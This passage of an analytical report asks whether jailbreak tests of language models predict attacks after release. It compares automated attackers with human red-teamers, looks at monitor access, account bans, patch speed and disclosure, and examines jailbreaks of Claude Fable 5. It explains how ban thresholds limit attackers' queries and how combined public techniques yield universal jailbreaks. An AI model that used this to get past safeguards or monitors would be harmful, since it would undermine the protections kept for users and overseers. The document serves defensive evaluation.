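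However, Li and colleagues found that some kinds of request, such as harassment and bullying, were harder for programs than for people. GPT-Red, on the other hand, may find weaknesses that people have little reason to look for. When OpenAI trained an early version against nine models, attacks tailored to one often failed on the other eight. In the competition, by contrast, one person used near-copies of a single attack successfully on nine models. A person with limited time will usually prefer an attack that works on many models, while a program can search for weaknesses specific to each model.

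Some automated attacks succeed by exposing a weakness in the test instead of the model. In OpenAI's tests of whether models obey their developer's instructions, the attackers often exploited ambiguous rules or the model's inability to count, which would be of little use to a criminal. One of the automated attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* learned to raise its score by repetition. People exploit judges too, but an attacker that trains on the judge's score over many rounds is especially likely to find the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

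OpenAI accepts that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never considers. Chouldechova and colleagues regard manual red teaming as critical for uncovering new kinds of attack. They also cite Anthropic's view that red teaming is a qualitative method that can come before automated, quantitative tests. On this view, people discover an attack and a program then measures how often it works. This division of labour is sensible as long as people keep searching for new attacks once the automated tests begin.

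### Does it rank models in the same order?

An automated attack could be much weaker than human attackers and still show which of two models is harder to jailbreak. Leaderboards depend on this, but researchers have tested it less than either of the other claims.

In a counterexample from the 2024 study, Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than RR, another of the four defences, but Li and colleagues' red-teamers had more success against Cygnet than against RR. This is only one pair of defences, and Cygnet's automated results came from its developers, who may have tested it differently. Even two measures of the same people can disagree. The average time for a successful attack ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes across the four defences and didn't follow the success rates, though these averages leave out everyone who ran out of time.

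The 2025 comparison is more encouraging because the automated search and people both found GPT-5 Mini the hardest model to break. It was the hardest of four models for the search, both without a defence and with each of the seven defences tested. In three challenges, people attacked GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a model from Cohere. Their success rate per submission was lowest on GPT-5 Mini in all three, with or without a defence. These rates are unreliable for judging defences, but the differences between models were often tenfold or more. Uneven effort is less likely to explain a gap that large when it appears in every challenge.

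Automatically replaying human attacks also preserves much of the models' robustness ranking. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their saved attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding, and the Claude models as a group stayed ahead of Grok 4 and the GPT models. Open models and Amazon's Nova models remained weaker. The main change was that Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the easiest target for people, was no longer the easiest. On it, 45% of the saved attacks worked, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Nova 1 Premier.

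Replays take little effort, and a developer could use them to rank models roughly. But this replay isn't independent evidence for the original ranking, because its attacks came from the same people and the same competition, and each model faced attacks that had already worked against it. A program that invented its own attacks might rank the models differently.

Rankings become less trustworthy once a developer trains on the program's attacks. GPT-Red's success rate in the copied competition fell with successive OpenAI models, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reran the saved human attacks on GPT-5.6, and none worked, though the judge wrongly counted one as a success. Both results suggest that GPT-5.6 is harder to hijack than its predecessors. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the human attacks were fixed prompts written for older models, so neither test shows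 how well people would do with new attacks on GPT-5.6. Using GPT-Red to rank OpenAI's models against a competitor's would also be unfair, because the competitor's models haven't trained against it.

Existing tests could provide better evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, covers both Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, and its human competition, which Gray Swan held six times between late 2025 and August 2026. If Gray Swan published both sets of results for all the models it tests, anyone could count how many pairs of models the two tests rank in the same order. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would agree on about 39 of them.

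## Whether tests resemble attacks on deployed systems

Someone who attacks a released product can lose their account, find that last week's method has stopped working, or copy a stranger's jailbreak instead of searching for one. Few tests reproduce any of these conditions. Test scores could still be useful if they predicted what happens after release, but some differences between tests and deployment make attacks look easier than they are, and others make them look harder.

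| Condition | In many tests | After release | How the test makes the model look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Government testers see prototypes and the safety monitor's reasoning | Attackers see only the product | Weaker |
| Bans | Switched off | Developers ban flagged accounts | Weaker |
| Reward | A capped prize | Whatever the misuse is worth | Stronger |
| Time | Days to a few months | As long as the model is available | Stronger |
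| Sharing | Confidentiality agreements | Forums and social media | Stronger |
| People | Accepted applicants | Anyone, including criminals | Unclear |

### What government testers get that attackers don't

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had access to OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, unreleased safeguards, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. They could also read the safety monitor's chain of thought, the text it generates while checking whether a message breaks the rules. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts.

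A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning learns why a message was blocked and can keep trying without losing the account, while an outsider learns only that the message failed. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures the Institute found would be much harder for malicious users to reach. Experts testing under such conditions therefore probably need fewer hours than equally skilled outsiders would, but we don't know how many fewer. Nasr and colleagues' automated search did better against one prompt-injection defence when it had a full description, but it never had to avoid a ban.

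OpenAI also changed the system during the test. The two teams met about once a week, and the Institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained parts of its classifiers. Testers may therefore have found the jailbreaks from the first weeks in a version that no customer ever used. Early results apply less to the released model the more a developer learns from the test, so a forecast should come from a last round of testing on the exact version that ships.

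Some of the flaws were outside the classifiers, like the deployment fault in Anthropic's first bounty. The Institute found product settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation.

### Attackers whom tests leave out

The size of a prize limits how much work is worth doing to win it. Suppose a specialist values her time at $200 an hour. A $50,000 prize justifies up to 250 hours of work if she is certain to win, but only 50 if she thinks her chance is one in five. A criminal group might value the same jailbreak at much more than $50,000 and pay for a much longer search.

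Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, criticise how companies receive reports of jailbreaks. They object to confidentiality agreements and to bounties that run for only a month or two and cover very specific targets. Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has fixed, and OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, reply and finding. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has had trouble reporting jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

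Confidentiality keeps dangerous methods from spreading, but it also prevents participants from combining their ideas. Ten people who each know one technique and never talk can try ten techniques. If they share their techniques, they can also try 45 pairs. With 67 techniques, the number in FAR.AI's published standard, there are 2,211 pairs. Combinations can succeed where single techniques fail. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. These results appear to be FAR.AI's for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

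Malicious users don't apply to bounties, and some well-meaning experts don't either. One commenter on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that OpenAI's biology bounty matched their interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show that dangerous people want to jailbreak models, but not how many queries or hours they need or how their skill compares with that of competition entrants.

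### How bans cap an attacker's queries

In a laboratory, the tester chooses the query budget. In a deployed product, the budget depends partly on how often the developer flags messages and how many flags lead to a ban. Let f be the chance that a monitor flags any one of the attacker's queries, and let m be the number of flags that triggers a ban. If the flags are independent, an account lasts on average

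m / f queries.

If each query has a 50% chance of being flagged and five flags lead to a ban, an attacker is banned after ten queries on average. The following table applies this rule to three hypothetical attackers.

| Attacker | Queries needed | Accounts used, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who copies a working jailbreak | 2 | 1 |
| A person who searches by hand | 40 | About 4 |
| An automated search | 10,000 | About 1,000 |

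Bans therefore make automated searching much harder, cause some trouble for a person who searches by hand, and barely affect someone who copies an existing jailbreak. This is a reason to be careful with results from automated attackers, because a program and a person with the same success rate in a test without bans could do very differently against the deployed product.

There is some evidence for the part about automated searches. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report that their method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, is hard to stop by looking at single interactions but causes many flags while it searches, so developers need to monitor across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that, by the end of the intensive testing of OpenAI's safeguards, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and caused many flags. OpenAI concludes that monitoring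 would probably catch a malicious user who tried to develop one, and that the user would eventually be banned. That is plausible, but bans were turned off during the test, so it couldn't show how many attackers would have been stopped or how many would have come back with a new account.

Published success rates also assume a different query limit from the one a ban imposes. A tester who reports ASR@10 usually allows ten fresh queries for each request on the list, whereas a ban depends on flags accumulated across everything the user sends. If an account lasts ten queries and the attacker has ten requests, she has one query for each. The relevant figure is then closer to ASR@1 than to ASR@10, unless she cares about only one of the requests.

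A developer that bans people after very few flags will also ban some ordinary users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of a programmer's messages, she collects five flags in 1,000 messages and loses her account under the rule above. Developers can reduce this problem by counting only recent flags or giving more weight to serious ones. But a classifier that blocks more harmless requests, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5, makes each flag weaker evidence of bad intent, so a wide safety margin is hard to combine with a strict ban.

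### How long a jailbreak lasts

Tests usually record a jailbreak as a success without tracking whether it keeps working, but the developer of a deployed product may fix it the next day. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in the released ChatGPT Agent. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

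A jailbreak lasts until the developer learns of it and fixes it, and learning of it can take much longer than fixing it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including a redacted answer about building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form, but neither lets a user describe the method. Criminals have good reason to keep the jailbreaks they find private, so the most dangerous ones may also last the longest.

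Companies disagree about the second part. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The fast repair of ChatGPT Agent doesn't settle the disagreement, because the attack depended partly on conventional software flaws, which are usually easier to correct than a model's behaviour.

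Fixes can also be incomplete. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A ban after five blocked attempts would reduce that chance to 5%. The classifier and the ban are much stronger together than either is alone, but a test of only the classifier would not show this. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

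### One person searches and many copy

Sharing a universal jailbreak spreads the time spent discovering it over everyone who copies it. Suppose that a jailbreak takes 50 hours to discover and five minutes to copy, and that 50 people a day copy it. If the developer fixes it after one day, the discovery time averages one hour per copier. If the fix takes 20 days, 1,000 people copy it and the average falls to three minutes, although each copier still spends five minutes copying it.

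For a novice, then, what matters is how often a working jailbreak is available. Suppose that new public jailbreaks appear at random at an average rate of λ per day, and that each works for L days. The share of days on which at least one works is

1 − e^(−λL).

| A new public jailbreak appears every | Fixed after 1 day | Fixed after 20 days | Fixed after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3% | 49% | 95% |
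| 300 days | 0.3% | 6% | 26% |

Only the product of the rate and the lifetime matters, so a developer gains as much by making jailbreaks ten times rarer as by fixing them ten times faster. The effort an expert needs to find a jailbreak affects only the rate, and only loosely, because the rate also depends on how many experts are searching and whether they publish. A model that takes seven hours to jailbreak could therefore be safer for the public than one that takes 70, if its developer fixes jailbreaks quickly.

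The formula treats each jailbreak as separate, which is optimistic for the weakest models. When combinations of public techniques produce tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, fixing one leaves the rest working. Because the techniques are already public, a novice may not have to wait for an expert to publish anything.

Copying a public jailbreak isn't always easy. In the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute case, an expert found and applied one. A novice may have to try jailbreaks from several posts before one works. An estimate in minutes is therefore reasonable for someone who has been given a working method, but may be too low for someone who has to search for one.

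A ban on sharing would also have drawbacks. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is only fully fixed when all of them know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the bounty agreements don't clearly allow the finder to tell a second company. They propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer at once and let the finder publish after a delay.

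### Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case for comparing a test result with what happened after public release is Anthropic's Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and safeguards meant to keep users from misusing them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | Governments, outside organisations and Anthropic's staff test the safeguards for thousands of hours and find no universal jailbreak |
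| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspends it for everyone |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), which draws partly on unnamed sources, reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on a call about something else. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also cites an unnamed source for Jassy's warning. The sequence is therefore fairly well supported.

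The severity of the jailbreak is less certain. According to Nolan, Amazon's researchers documented it as a way to get information that attackers could use. Anthropic considers it minor because it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in that judgement, but comparing the jailbreak's output with that of other models is the right test, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it.

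Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity reflects the same reasoning. Besides the effort and availability of a technique, it scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helps with. If Anthropic is right about the other models, Amazon's find would score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools. None of the three common measures includes a similar criterion. A query count or a time shows that the attacker got an answer, but not whether a weaker model would have given the same answer freely.

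Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) accepts that someone bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic disputes that Pliny's examples show a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Without an agreed threshold for what counts as a jailbreak, the time to Fable 5's first jailbreak could be two days or still unknown.

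The pre-release tests are consistent with the events of that week, because the testers had looked for a universal jailbreak and Amazon found a narrow one. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks. But the government treated a narrow jailbreak as a reason to act, and the company's headline result was about universal ones. If Anthropic had also published how long its testers took to find their first narrow jailbreak, officials could have compared that with Amazon's two days and seen whether the find was a surprise.

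On June 30, three weeks after launch, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. But the public had been able to use the model for only three days, so the observation of public attackers was censored at three days, although invited experts continued testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing on August 3, mention only the alleged narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, which weakly suggests that no universal one was public after another month of general access.

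### Scores before release and breaks after it

To find out whether a measure predicts anything, we would need its value for a number of models before release and the date on which someone first broke each model in public. Very few developers have published both. The nearest cases are these:

| System | Earlier or separate test | Reported break | Same kind of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours | Narrow jailbreak within two days of release | No |
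| ChatGPT Agent | Testing of its biological safeguards from May 2025 | CAISI's hijacking attack, by September 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | The same programme of testing | Automated attack on its input classifier, by February 2026 | In part |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Withstood all of FAR.AI's static attacks | Universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, by August 2026 | In part |

None of the four cases is a clean comparison between tests and attacks. The earlier tests of ChatGPT Agent concerned what it would tell its user about biology, while CAISI attacked the user through the agent. The automated attack on GPT-5 came about six months after release, but it beat only one component of the system, and its developers included people from the institute that had tested the safeguards. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its commercial release, and it is unclear whether the test came before the reported jailbreak. That jailbreak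 would be consistent with FAR.AI's estimate if it took an adaptive attack costing more than $14,000.

No published evidence here lets us choose between queries, time and expert effort as predictors. Even a few good cases would help only a little, because a measure with no predictive value would still rank three models in the right order by chance one time in six, and four models one time in 24.

Since the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tested, a prediction that a new model will be jailbroken is probably right, but it doesn't help a customer choose between two models or a developer decide when to release one. A useful forecast has to predict when a model will be jailbroken or how much effort that will take.

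Such a forecast also has to account for how many people attack the product. Suppose that "thousands of hours" of testing on Fable 5 meant 3,000. The upper limit on the rate is then one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, the same as for Anthropic's first bounty. Now suppose that the model has 200 million users and that one in a million of them spends an hour a day attacking it, which makes 200 hours a day. At the upper limit, the first universal jailbreak would take five days on average. At one per 100,000 hours, which fits the test result even better, it would take 500 days. The test therefore can't distinguish a safeguard that lasts five days from one that lasts more than a year, even if public attackers are exactly as skilled as the testers.

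Breaks after release are also hard to date. A public claim may be exaggerated, as Anthropic says Pliny's was, and a criminal won't announce a success, so the first known break may not be the first. A model's safeguards may also change within a month of launch while its name stays the same. Fable 5 had a new classifier within about three weeks, so anyone who broke it later would be breaking a system that the pre-release red-teamers never saw.

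Much of the missing information exists but is private. The Star reports that the UK AI Security Institute shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Bounty participants can't publish their attempts, and companies rarely report how many flags a successful attacker triggered or how long a jailbreak kept working. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

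Anthropic has opened one channel that could produce better data. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that researchers can now submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Anyone may take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so a long wait for the first serious report could mean either that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak or that the people who could do it are doing paid work instead.
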